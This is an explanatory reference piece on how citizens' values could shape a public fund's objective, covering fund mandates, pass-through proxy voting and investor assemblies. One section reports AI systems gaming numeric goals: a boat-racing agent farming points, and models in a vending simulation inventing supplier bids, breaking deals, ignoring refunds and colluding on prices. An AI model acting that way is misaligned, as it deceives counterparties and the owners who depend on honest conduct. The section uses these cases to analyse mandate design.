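# How citizen-owners' values can set a public fund's objective

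## What a fund's objective contains and why owners might set it

A public fund is a pool of money that a government invests on behalf of its population. Some, called sovereign wealth funds, hold a country's oil revenue or surplus foreign currency. Others pay public pensions. There are more than 100 sovereign wealth funds, which together manage more than US$10 trillion.

A public fund's citizen-owners are the members of the public who own it in common. The fund objective is the written statement of what the fund's manager must pursue, and within what limits. Politicians and officials usually write it. In a few places the owners have had a more direct say, through ballots or panels drawn by lot, and researchers have begun to test whether AI systems could collect or represent owners' views. Any such method requires elicitation, which means finding out what people want by asking them, having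 them vote, or watching them choose. It also requires aggregation, which means combining their answers into one decision by a stated rule.

Citizens own a public fund in a looser sense than shareholders own a company. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), the State legally owns Norway's oil fund, and an Act of Parliament fixes its purpose. Azerbaijan's State Oil Fund names the country's current and future generations as its owners in a case study in the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016). In either case, citizens normally cannot sell a share of the fund or take it to a competitor. In *Prime Minister Carney announces the Canada Strong Fund* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada promised that individual Canadians could also buy a small piece of a new national fund. A buyer would then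 hold an investor's claim in addition to the stake that every Canadian has through the state.

Several layers of decision-makers stand between citizen-owners and a fund's investments. The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary rules that sovereign funds drew up in 2008, leave the objective to "the owner" and daily management to independent staff. In practice "the owner" means the government. In Australia, for example, voters elect a parliament, which set up the Future Fund in 2006 to cover pension promises for which the government had put no money aside. The founding Act lets two ministers give written directions to a Board of Guardians, and the Board decides what to buy. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Future Fund Investment Mandate Direction 2024* (2024) reports that the ministers consulted the Board before they settled the present direction, which dates from November 2024,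 but it mentions no public consultation. Parliament had no power to veto the direction. Australians who dislike it can vote against the government at the next election, but that vote also covers everything else the government did.

### The parts of an objective

The Australian Government's *Future Fund Investment Mandate Direction 2024* (2024), a short legal text, and its parent Act together contain all the parts a fund objective needs.

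The purpose is what the money is ultimately for, in this case those unfunded pensions. The quantity to maximise is the fund's return "over the long term", with a benchmark of at least 4 to 5 percentage points a year above consumer price inflation. The Board must also limit risk to an "acceptable, but not excessive" level, measured in terms such as the probability of a loss in a particular year. The ministers let the Board choose the actual number, whereas Norway fixes most of the risk in advance with a 70 per cent share for equities.

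Exclusions are things the manager may not do, however profitable. The Future Fund may hold only financial assets and may not own more than 20 per cent of a listed foreign company. Its Board must also avoid conduct likely to damage the government's reputation in financial markets. Other funds bar particular products, or companies that behave in particular ways.

An exchange rate is how much financial return the owners would give up for a stated amount of another goal. This was the contentious part of the 2024 rewrite. The ministers told the Board to "have regard to" three national priorities: the energy transition, the supply of housing, and infrastructure in Australia. But they gave the duty to maximise return precedence over all three. In their explanatory statement, they wrote that the Board might prefer a priority investment to a "similar" opportunity elsewhere. The priorities therefore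 serve only as a tie-breaker, with an exchange rate of zero. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a tie, because the text doesn't settle whether, for example, a housing project that promises 6.9 per cent is similar to a foreign toll road that promises 7.0 per cent. Canada's fund will face the same difficulty. In *Canada Strong Fund* (2026), the Government of Canada committed $25 billion over three years to building up the country's industry and infrastructure at market-rate returns. Those two aims conflict when important projects return less than the market rate.

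The horizon is the period over which the manager's results count. The Australian direction does not define "long term" in years, so there is no date on which anyone could declare the benchmark missed. The last part of an objective is a rule for revising it. The Australian direction has no expiry date, but ministers may replace it at any time, provided they consult the Board and wait at least 15 days before the new text takes effect.

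### The case for owners' welfare

The best-known argument for asking owners what they want comes from the economics of companies. In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that managers should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and that shareholders could then spend the proceeds on good causes themselves. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agreed that managers work for the shareholders, but disputed that shareholders want only money, since the same people pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken. They argued that Friedman's division of labour holds where profit and harm are separable, meaning that owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Charitable giving meets this condition, but selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings does not, because giving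 shareholders the profit to spend on gun-control campaigns may well achieve less than not selling the magazines.

Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, illustrate the point with Costco, an American retailer that sells chickens raised with antibiotics, which encourages resistant bacteria. Suppose that dropping the drugs would cost the company 120 and spare other people 180 of harm, and that repairing the harm would also cost 180. If Costco keeps the drugs and its owners donate the whole 120 to treating infections, 60 of the harm remains, so dropping the drugs is better. If repair cost less than 120, Friedman would be right that the company should take the profit.

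Whether the owners would vote to drop the drugs depends on how much they care about other people. Let λ be the weight an owner puts on others' welfare, from 0 for someone who counts only their own money to 1 for someone who counts a stranger's dollar like their own. With three equal owners, each loses 40 personally. Everyone else gains 180 minus the 80 that the other two owners lose. An owner therefore votes to stop if

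−40 + λ(180 − 80) > 0, that is, if λ > 2/5.

With 100 equal owners, the personal loss shrinks to 1.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.02. In a national fund with millions of owners, the threshold would be close to zero, so anyone who cared about others at all would vote for any measure whose benefits exceeded its costs.

I would not lean on that last result, because it depends on how the model counts other people.

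In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales assumed that shareholders feel responsible only for a share of the harm proportional to their holding. On that assumption, the same figures give a threshold of 120/180, or two thirds, whether the company has three owners or five million. The two models predict very different votes from the same citizens, and only evidence about how people actually choose can show which is more accurate. Both models also depend on shareholders agreeing on the figures. Some shareholders may see an abortion pill as a large benefit and others as a large harm, and Hart and Zingales concede that a majority vote may then miss the best outcome for the shareholders as a group.

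The argument also applies to funds, most strongly where people cannot leave. An investor who dislikes a mutual fund's policy can move to another fund. A member of a compulsory pension plan cannot, and for such plans Hart and Zingales considered a vote of the members the only workable solution. Without a vote, managers either ignore everything except money or guess at the members' values, and may substitute their own. Citizen-owners are in the same position. In an October 2025 lecture, reviewed by the corporate governance research network ECGI, Zingales argued that if 51 per cent of a drug company's shareholders refuse to share vaccines with Africa, they impose a "utility tax" on those who wanted to share them. On this view, a return-only objective is also a choice among values, and owners who hold other values lose by it.

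### The case for return alone

Most governments have nonetheless chosen financial return as the objective. The Santiago Principles recommend that investment decisions aim at the highest risk-adjusted financial return. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance says in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that the oil fund is "not a policy tool" for anything but long-term saving, and that political priorities belong in the state budget. Transfers from the fund will pay for about 27 per cent of that budget in 2026. Parliament can spend the money on climate or housing after publicly weighing each against schools and hospitals, whereas a fund manager who pursued the same goals through investments would make those choices out of public view.

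Peter Costello, who was treasurer when Australia created the Future Fund, made a related objection to the 2024 rewrite. In *Statement by Hon. Peter Costello 21/11/2024 Future Fund Mandate* (Costello, 2024), he warned that it would let future governments direct the money "according to the whim of the day" and hide subsidies outside the budget. The direction as written does not authorise subsidies, since return takes precedence. His worry about later governments is stronger, because ministers can rewrite the direction and Parliament cannot stop them.

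Two leaders of Norway's central bank, which manages the country's oil fund, once advised against putting climate goals in the fund's mandate, as BloombergQuint's *Norway's $1.4 Trillion Fund Warns Climate Goals May Hit Returns* reported. They wrote that such a goal presupposes either that markets misprice climate risk and the fund knows better, or that the fund should aim for something other than the highest return. They saw too little evidence of mispricing. Many funds now take the more optimistic view that considering climate change can improve returns. In the 2026 climate survey by IFSWF, 74 per cent of respondents cited better long-term returns as their main reason for considering climate change, and 29 per cent had formal climate mandates. The answers don't show what the funds would do if the climate-friendly investment paid less.

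The case for a public fund to pursue only returns is strongest for domestic companies, because citizen-owners also elect a government that can tax or ban pollution at home. Hart and Zingales accept that maximising value is right where the state has already priced the harm correctly. But a fund that invests worldwide owns parts of factories that its own parliament cannot regulate. The government can only pay to repair the harm those factories do, which may cost more than preventing it, although a fund with a small holding may not be able to force prevention either. In 2017, Hart and Zingales also could not rule out that, if shareholders' values differ enough, the known paradoxes of voting might make market value the best available target.

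### Why gaps matter more with an AI manager

No objective covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals engineers give AI systems with the contracts people sign. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and some cases cost too much to write down. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose for a court or later negotiation to fill. People manage with such contracts because law and shared custom supply the missing terms.

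The Future Fund direction depends on the same support. Its terms "acceptable", "have regard to" and "best practice" work because experienced board members know roughly what the ministers meant. The ministers can also ask the Board for an explanation, since the Act requires it to keep them informed.

An optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a stated measure, has no such understanding unless somebody builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a program that OpenAI rewarded with points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

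A fund could go wrong in the same way. The direction's suggested measure of risk is the probability of a loss in a given year. Suppose strategy A earns 12 per cent in nineteen years out of twenty and loses 60 per cent in the other, while strategy B earns 10 per cent in four years out of five and loses 5 per cent in the fifth. A has the lower probability of loss, 5 per cent against 20, and the higher simple average return, 8.4 per cent against 7, so an optimiser scored on those two numbers would pick A. Yet over twenty years at those frequencies, $100 grows to about $345 under A and $374 under B, and A's owners lose more than half their money in a single year. A competent board would notice the problem, because its members know that the size of a loss matters as well as its probability.

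Unlike the boat racer, current language models have learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text. But a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs gives some reason to doubt that they act on it when the goal is a number. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the standard version, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored only on its final money balance. In a competitive run, Andon Labs told each model to make more money than its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182. Along the way, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6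 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. This was a simulation with a deliberately crude instruction, and newer models may behave better. But "make more money than the others" is fairly close to "maximise the return", and people drafting a mandate for a human board would not think to include terms such as honesty towards suppliers.

### Five tests for a target that owners can delegate

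The following tests are this reference's own way of judging whether a target is precise enough to hand to an AI manager. They are not an established standard.

- Coverage: the target gives the manager an answer for the decisions that will actually come up, including those that nobody mentioned when the owners gave their views. A ban on tobacco covers one industry and leaves the manager guessing about the next controversial product.
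- Exchange rate: the target states how much financial return the owners would give up for a stated amount of each other goal. Zero is an acceptable rate, whereas a bare instruction to "consider" housing supplies none.
- Stability: the owners would give much the same answer if somebody asked them again later, in other words or after more time to think. If a small change of wording reverses the result, the manager is following the questionnaire more than the owners.
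- Checkability: an outsider can establish whether the manager kept to the target without relying on the manager's own account. A return measured against a published index passes easily, while "responsible investment" fails until somebody fixes what counts as responsible.
- Rule for revision: the target specifies who may change it, when and by what procedure, and the manager can neither block nor steer the change. Populations turn over and people change their minds, so a target without such a rule would in time bind owners who never agreed to it.

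## Pass-through voting at BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

The longest record of how fund investors respond when offered a say comes from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three American firms that specialise in index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list and keeps them for as long as the company stays on it. According to Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon’s Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms*, the three firms together own about 20 per cent of the average company in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies.

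Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. When a fund owns the shares, its manager's staff usually vote on its behalf, which is called proxy voting. The economist Nicola Persico notes that environmental and social questions often touch people's moral beliefs and that the public is increasingly polarised on them, yet individual investors in index funds do not vote on them. Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors direct the votes attached to their portion of the fund's shares.

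### From a share to a vote

At Vanguard, an investor logs in to an account and picks one of five voting policies, which are ready-made sets of rules for casting proxy votes. Vanguard uses brokers' records to work out what proportion of the fund the investor owns. Before a company meeting, it leaves out any shares the fund has lent and votes the investor's proportion of the rest according to the chosen policy. The choice covers every participating fund the investor holds, including funds that join the programme later, until the investor changes it. If an investor makes no choice, the fund votes by its own policy.

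At ExxonMobil's meeting in May 2026, for example, the board sought approval to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) reports that investors who had chosen to follow the company's board voted in favour, as did those who had chosen the policy of Egan-Jones, a firm that advises shareholders on voting. Egan-Jones found the company's reasons for the move reasonable. Vanguard's own two voting teams also supported it. Glass Lewis, a larger advisory firm, opposed the move under its policy for investors concerned with environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. It objected that the new bylaws would in effect end shareholders' right to act by written consent without a meeting.

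Suppose a Vanguard fund held one million votable Exxon shares, and its investors took part and chose voting policies at the programme's average rates for 2026. Investors would have directed the votes of about 38,000 shares. About 4,500 of those would have gone against the move under the ESG policy, and about 100 more under a policy that copies other shareholders' votes. The fund would have cast the remaining 995,000 or so in favour. The move passed with 28.7 per cent of all Exxon shareholders' votes against it, the pensions magazine IPE reported.

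The fund splits its votes in proportion to its investors' choices instead of combining those choices into a single position. The choices don't affect what the fund owns. An investor who picks the ESG policy holds as much Exxon as before, at the same price and with the same risk.

### What the menus offer

Two of Vanguard's five voting policies are mechanical. The Company Board-Aligned Policy follows the recommendation of each company's directors, and Mirror Voting votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. The other three policies involve judgement. Egan-Jones's Wealth-Focused Policy rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly add to the company's revenue. Glass Lewis's ESG Policy is based on the belief that better disclosure on such matters can reduce a company's risks. The funds' trustees adopt the Fund Proxy Policy, and Vanguard's staff apply it.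 It is the default, but investors can also actively choose it.

Vanguard (2025) published the percentage of votes cast in favour under each policy. The figures below are for its fund that tracks the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, from April to June 2025.

| Policy | Directors | Auditors | Executive pay | Shareholder proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
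| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 98 | 99 | 68 | 37 |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 76 | 44 | 56 | 63 |
| Vanguard's own | 99 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

Some of these results would be hard to guess from the policies' names. Somebody who chose the ESG policy because of climate change also declined to support 56 per cent of the auditors. An investor who chose the wealth-focused policy, perhaps to keep politics out of business, opposed nearly a third of pay packages and backed more than four times as many shareholder proposals as Vanguard did. Investors who agree with a policy on emissions but not on auditors have to accept or reject the whole policy. In principle, an AI system that knew a person's views could vote on each item separately.

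BlackRock lets large institutions in some pooled funds apply their own voting policy, which they may commission from an advisory firm. Clients with a separate account can also override a policy at particular companies. Other eligible clients pick from 16 ready-made policies, of which seven come from Glass Lewis, seven from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and two from Egan-Jones. They include Catholic policies, a climate policy and policies written for public pension funds and union-linked pension plans. Any client may instead leave the votes to BlackRock.

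State Street's menu resembles BlackRock's. State Street Global Advisors' *Proxy Voting Choice Empowers Investors* lists seven standard policies from ISS and an eighth, developed by ISS for State Street, that follows company boards. For the 2025 season, State Street added policies from Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis, which brought the maximum to 11, and one from Bowyer Research that is open only to American government bodies (State Street, 2025).

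None of these menus includes a question about how much return an investor would give up for other goals. Vanguard describes its policies as reflecting different beliefs about what drives long-term returns, and Glass Lewis justifies its ESG policy by its effect on companies' risks. An investor might choose the ESG policy because they expect it to improve returns, or because they would accept a lower return for a cleaner environment, and their recorded choice would be the same either way. The wealth-focused policy comes closest to specifying a tradeoff, because it allows no loss of return for the sake of other goals.

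The blog post *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (2025) argues that none of the large index managers offers an option focused on reducing externalities, the costs that companies impose on outsiders. This criticism is fair for Vanguard but less clearly so for BlackRock and State Street, whose menus include an ISS policy with explicitly "financial and social" objectives and another that promotes support for environmental stewardship and human rights. But even these policies don't indicate how much return their users would sacrifice.

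ExxonMobil's own programme, for individuals who hold its shares directly, offers only one voting option. Wilson (2026) wrote in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* that more than 100,000 people had enrolled, and that their votes would automatically follow every board recommendation unless they overrode it. At the May 2026 meeting, a shareholder proposal to add more options won 23.5 per cent of the vote, IPE reported.

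### How many investors choose

At the end of June 2026, BlackRock's clients were using the programme for $923 billion of index-fund shares. That was 23 per cent of the $3.96 trillion eligible, or 10.5 per cent of the $8.79 trillion that BlackRock manages in index equities. These figures don't show how many people made a choice, because one pension fund can choose for thousands of members who never see the voting options. BlackRock opened the programme to institutions in 2022 and to individual Americans only later. It mostly votes the remaining shares using its own judgement. According to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), the firm votes more than three quarters of its clients' listed equities under its standard policies.

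Vanguard's programme is much more of a test of individuals. In 2025 it had 82,000 participants, or 2 per cent of the roughly 4 million people who held the eight eligible funds. They held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion in those funds, or about 3.4 per cent. Vanguard (2025) also told employers that it was "on track to surpass a 10% participation rate among clients". That rate is a share of assets, not clients, and covers only accounts at Vanguard itself, where participants had about $6 billion of $63 billion. Subtracting those accounts from the totals leaves participants with roughly $3 billion of the $201 billion held through other brokers, or about 1.5 per cent.

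Participation in Vanguard's programme rose sharply in 2026, mostly because the programme itself had grown. Vanguard (2026) announced that participants had risen from 82,000 to 507,000 and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. The programme now covered 32 funds with about $4 trillion in assets and, by the count of Vanguard (2026) earlier that year, some 22 million eligible investors. Participation was therefore about 2.3 per cent by head and 3.8 per cent by assets, only slightly more than the year before. Keeping the rate steady while adding so many new people is still something of an achievement, and a new sign-up route through ProxyVote.com, a website that many shareholders already used, may have helped.

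Part of the growth also came from people choosing for others. The average participant's holding rose from about $110,000 to about $300,000, which suggests that large accounts joined. Nearly 80 sponsors of workplace pension plans, which together have more than one million members, now take part, as do state education savings plans. A sponsor's choice of policy for its plan shows what the sponsor wants.

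State Street's latest take-up figures are from the end of March 2025. More than 25,000 holders of its American funds had opted in, up 63 per cent in one quarter. State Street did not state how many holders were eligible, so their take-up rate cannot be compared with Vanguard's. More than 60 institutions had also joined, holding about 12 per cent of eligible institutional assets. The programme covered about $1.9 trillion in all.

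Institutions use voting choice much more than individuals do. They have staff to read the policies and often answer to their own trustees. In a Vanguard survey, 83 per cent of individual investors thought that managers should consider investors' preferences, and 57 per cent were interested in a programme of this kind, but only around one in fifty signs up. Probably some of the rest have not heard of the programme, some trust the manager, and some have reasonably judged that a few hundred shares cannot change the result of a vote at Exxon.

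### What the choosers picked, and what moved the figures

In 2025, Vanguard's own policy drew 35 per cent of participating assets, the board-aligned policy 24 per cent, the wealth-focused policy 23 per cent, the ESG policy 18 per cent and mirror voting 0.5 per cent. Vanguard (2025) wrote in its press release that no more than 35 per cent "of investors" had selected any one option, but the underlying table gives shares of assets, so an investor with $1 million counts as much as a hundred investors with $10,000 each.

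Taken over four years, the figures show large swings:

| Policy (% of participating assets) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own | 36 | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| Company Board-Aligned | 17 | 30 | 24 | 38 |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | – | – | 23 | 22 |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Mirror Voting | – | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not voting | 2 | 2 | – | – |

Most of the fall in the ESG row probably comes from a change in who was eligible rather than a loss of support. Vanguard began in 2023 with three funds, one of them an ESG fund whose investors had already shown an interest in the subject by buying it. In 2025 that fund's participants chose the ESG policy for 80 per cent of their assets, against 11 and 16 per cent in the other two original funds. If investors in those two funds had similar views in 2023, the ESG fund must have supplied about half of all participating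 money that year. Vanguard then added much larger general funds, so the ESG fund's share shrank. Within the ESG fund, support rose from 73 per cent in 2023 to 78 per cent in 2026, according to Segal's *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (2026).

Vanguard also changed the menu in 2025, dropping the option of not voting and adding the wealth-focused and mirror policies. The wealth-focused policy immediately drew 23 per cent, while the shares of the three older policies each fell by 6 to 8 points. It drew between 32 and 38 per cent in the three funds that joined that year, but between 1 and 18 per cent in the five older funds. Inertia would explain this, because investors in the older funds had already made a choice that stayed in force unless they changed it, whereas the newcomers saw the full menu from the start. But the newcomers may also have been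 wealthier. Two of the three new funds are designed to reduce tax, which tends to matter most to the wealthy, and wealthy investors favour the wealth-focused policy. Vanguard could distinguish between the explanations by showing different menus to randomly chosen investors.

The splits by age and sex, which cover only investors with accounts at Vanguard itself, seem firmer. In 2025 women put 28 per cent of their participating assets under the ESG policy and 14 per cent under the wealth-focused policy, while men put 16 per cent under the ESG policy and 26 per cent under the wealth-focused one. The ESG policy's share was 42 per cent among investors under 45 and 17 per cent among older ones. The gaps persisted in 2026, after the programme had grown enormously. For the ESG policy that year, Segal gives 25 per cent for women and 15 for men, and 38.8 per cent for investors under 30 against 16.2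 for those aged 62 to 80. Finer breakdowns are less reliable. The board-aligned policy took 39 per cent among people in their first year as Vanguard clients and 10 per cent among those in their second or third. No obvious difference in attitude would explain that, but a few large accounts in a small group could.

The default has by far the biggest influence on the votes. More than 96 per cent of the eligible money at Vanguard is voted under the funds' own policies because investors have not chosen another option. Under their own policies, the three managers rarely support shareholder proposals on environmental and social questions. Vanguard supported none of the 241 it considered at American companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). State Street supported 7 per cent of such proposals in 2025, according to the Society's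 *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity* (2026). In the year to June 2026, BlackRock supported one out of 318 worldwide, judging that many were over-reaching or lacked economic merit.

An investor who has never looked at the voting options has not deliberately left the votes to BlackRock's staff, although BlackRock calls doing so "itself a choice and a deliberate decision". That description may fit a pension fund with a board. Participants' choices don't show what everyone else wants either. In 2026 they placed only 28 per cent of their money under the default policy, but people who are content with the default have little reason to sign up.

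### The firms that write the policies

Managers buy most of the policies on these menus from proxy advisers, firms that research the questions on company ballots and recommend how to vote. ISS and Glass Lewis dominate the business and supply 14 of BlackRock's 16 policies. Republican politicians have criticised Glass Lewis for supporting environmental and social proposals. In October 2025, Glass Lewis said it would end its decades-old practice of issuing benchmark recommendations, its standard advice to all clients (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). ISS said it would continue to offer its own to investors who wanted them.

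The effect on the menus has been modest so far. BlackRock still listed a Glass Lewis benchmark policy in mid-2026, and Vanguard, which never offered one, kept the Glass Lewis ESG policy. The larger change is that managers have added policies that satisfy critics of ESG, notably Egan-Jones's wealth-focused policy, which both Vanguard and State Street added in 2025. The timing fits the political pressure, though the managers present the additions as widening choice.

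An investor who picks a voting policy by name relies on a private firm to keep its rules roughly the same. Vanguard warns that the advisers use discretion and that particular votes may differ from what an investor expected. If an adviser withdraws or rewrites a policy under pressure, the effect of thousands of standing instructions can change even if no investor has changed their mind. A public fund that took its policies from the same advisers would have this problem too, and the political pressure might come from another country.

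### When choice leaves investors worse off

Hart and Zingales favoured votes by the members of compulsory pension plans because managers would otherwise ignore or guess at members' values. Malenko and Malenko (2023), in *Voting Choice*, examined the possible drawbacks of such votes with a model in which investors either leave their vote to the fund manager or cast it themselves. If investors know something relevant that the manager does not, letting them vote generally helps everyone. But if they only have different preferences, too many may keep their votes, because each considers their own preference and overlooks what the group loses when the manager's knowledge no longer decides the outcome.

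Suppose, for example, that three people hold equal stakes in a company through one fund. A proposal is equally likely to earn or cost each of them 3, and only the fund manager has done the research to know which. Two of them also favour the proposal on principle and value its passing at 4 each, while the third objects to it just as strongly.

If all three investors leave the vote to a manager who cares only about returns, the proposal passes only when it makes money. Each of the two supporters can expect 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5 and the opponent 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5, for a total of 6.5. If the supporters vote for themselves, they have a majority and the proposal always passes. Financial gains and losses then average zero, so each supporter can expect 4 and the opponent −4, for a total of 4. The supporters each gain 0.5 by keeping their votes, and the opponent loses 3.5.

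The conclusion depends on how strongly people feel about the principle. If it were worth 10 to each of them instead of 4, direct voting would produce the higher total, 10 against 9.5. So the disagreement over whether investors or managers should vote is partly empirical. It depends on how much people's values are worth to them and how much good the manager's research does, and pass-through programmes measure neither.

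The revised paper, *Voting Choice* (2026), also covers the manager's incentives. Research costs money, and a manager has less reason to pay for it when investors have taken back many of the votes. At present rates of participation this can hardly matter at Vanguard, which still controls almost all of its votes, but it would matter if most investors took part. Menus reduce the problem because an investor who picks a policy leaves the research to a proxy adviser, though the quality of the vote then depends on that adviser.

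### Votes by wealth and votes by head

*Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) models how shareholder voting, which counts votes by share, interacts with elections, which count them by person. In the model, if shareholders push companies towards social goals that voters do not share, voters can undo the effect through the political system. When nothing obstructs policymaking, they undo it completely, and it makes no difference who votes at companies. When policy does face obstacles, socially minded companies can make up for some of what governments fail to do. But these companies pursue the social goals of the people who own the most shares, and citizens as a whole may end up worse off.

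Vanguard clients' choice of voting policy varied with their wealth in 2025. Those with less than $100,000 in investable assets at Vanguard put 40 per cent of their participating money under the ESG policy and 8 per cent under the wealth-focused one. Those with over $5 million put 13 per cent under the ESG policy and 30 per cent under the wealth-focused one. Vanguard's own policy received between 34 and 38 per cent in every band.

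| Investable assets at Vanguard | ESG policy | Wealth-focused policy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 40% | 8% |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 35% | 10% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 30% | 11% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 22% | 17% |
| Over $5 million | 13% | 30% |
| All, weighted by assets | 18% | 24% |

Vanguard does not give the number of people in each band. If all five bands had equal numbers and each person counted once, the ESG policy would have about 28 per cent and the wealth-focused policy about 15, reversing their order. Participants probably include many more small investors than multimillionaires, which would widen the gap. The estimate is rough because the figures within each band still weight people by their holdings, and it covers only the minority who took part.

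In a public fund, where every citizen holds an equal share, that reweighting would happen automatically. A retired millionaire and a student would each direct the same number of votes, so the fund's votes would split according to how many citizens took each side. Companies would still count votes by share, however, so the fund's citizens would vote alongside other shareholders whose influence depends on their wealth. If Döttling and colleagues are right about politics, the fund's votes may also add little at companies that the citizens' own government can regulate, and more at foreign ones.

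Giving citizens equal shares does not solve the problem of owners who make no choice. If a national fund copied Vanguard's programme and drew the same response, about 98 per cent of citizens would not choose a policy, and whoever set the default, whether the government or the fund's managers, would control nearly all the votes. The fund could instead divide the inactive citizens' votes in the same proportions as the active ones', but each active citizen would then decide about fifty votes, and there is no evidence in the Vanguard data that those who sign up resemble those who do not.

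Splitting the votes also weakens the fund's influence. Suppose it owns 1.5 per cent of a company, and its citizens divide 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal. Pass-through voting yields 0.9 per cent for and 0.6 against, so the fund moves the result by 0.3 points. If it cast all its votes with the majority, it would move the result by 1.5 points, five times as much. It would then cast no votes for the minority's side, which is normal when a group decides together. An assembly of owners accepts this when it settles one position for the whole fund after discussion.

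## Owner assemblies and the Dutch retail pension fund's binding vote

A fund can also put its question to a small number of owners and give them time to study it. A mini-public is a group drawn by lot to resemble a population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and recommend what to do. Most mini-publics have advised governments. Hart, Landemore and Zingales note in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (2026) that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had counted 733 of them in 34 countries by 2023. In Ireland, panels of around 100 people considered same-sex marriage and abortion before voters approved both in referendums.

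Selection by lot usually takes two steps. Organisers invite a large random sample, most of whom do not reply. They then draw a group from the volunteers, using stratification to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. This partly corrects for some kinds of people volunteering more than others, but only on characteristics that the organisers have measured.

The aim of an owner assembly is to find people's considered preferences, meaning what they want after receiving information and having time to reflect. An ordinary poll also counts the answers of people who have never thought about the question, and few people have thought much about how their pension fund invests.

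### The proposal for investor assemblies

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, worked with the political theorist Hélène Landemore to adapt the method to index funds. They propose that a randomly drawn assembly of a fund's investors decide, or at least recommend, how the fund votes on environmental, social and political questions.

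They do not think pass-through voting would work. An investor in an S&P 500 fund owns a sliver of 500 companies and has almost no chance of deciding any vote, so it is rational not to spend time studying one. This "rational apathy" would explain the low take-up. Those who do pick a policy may know little more than those who don't. The manager also chooses which policies to offer, and whoever sets the options often has more influence than the people choosing among them. If take-up did rise, power would be concentrated again in the few proxy advisers that write the policies. They think elected investor representatives would not help either, because the same apathetic investors would have to read the candidates' statements.

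Under the proposal, every investor who does not opt out receives lottery tickets in proportion to the money they have in the fund. Organisers draw 150 different people, and each has one vote in the assembly. Suppose a million investors hold $20,000 each and another million hold $10,000 each. The first group owns two thirds of the money, so it fills 100 of the 150 seats. If 70 per cent of that group are men, organisers draw men from it until 70 have accepted, then fill the remaining seats the same way.

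The assembly meets for two weekends each autumn, before the next season of company meetings. On the first weekend, members split into 15 groups of ten, each with a human or AI facilitator who makes sure everybody gets to speak. Each group proposes two topics, and the whole assembly picks two or more of these. A committee of members then chooses the information and experts. A month later, the assembly meets again to discuss the evidence and write voting guidelines for the fund. At first the guidelines would be advisory, and the fund would have to give detailed reasons for overruling them. The next year's assembly, with new members, could tighten any guideline that the fund had applied badly.

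Hart and colleagues give two examples of possible guidelines. Under one, the fund would support cuts in carbon dioxide emissions that cost no more than $100 a ton. Under the other, it would try to prevent "undue animal suffering". Because the carbon guideline sets a dollar limit, an outsider with an estimate of the costs could check whether the fund followed it. The animal guideline leaves the manager to decide what is undue. Hart and colleagues are not worried about this, partly because the activists who write most shareholder proposals would learn to write them to fit the guidelines. That may work for votes on written proposals, but a manager who picks investments has no activist to turn a vague guideline into a yes-or-no question.

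The number 150 comes from arithmetic on small samples. If a group makes up a fraction x of the investors, the chance that an assembly of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − x)^n.

A group that makes up 2 per cent of investors has an 86.7 per cent chance of being represented by at least one member in an assembly of 100, and a 95.2 per cent chance in an assembly of 150. The draw can also turn a minority into a majority. A position that 49 per cent of investors hold would win a simple majority in an assembly of 150 more than a third of the time. Hart and colleagues therefore require a 60 per cent majority, which cuts the chance to less than half a per cent.

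The higher threshold would block some measures that most investors support. A measure with 60 per cent support would pass only about half the time, and one with 55 per cent support would usually fail. Hart and colleagues accept this, at least for the early years, because they consider imposing an unpopular rule worse than missing a popular one. Their reasoning treats the existing policy as neutral, which is hard to reconcile with Zingales's own view that a return-only policy taxes owners who hold other values.

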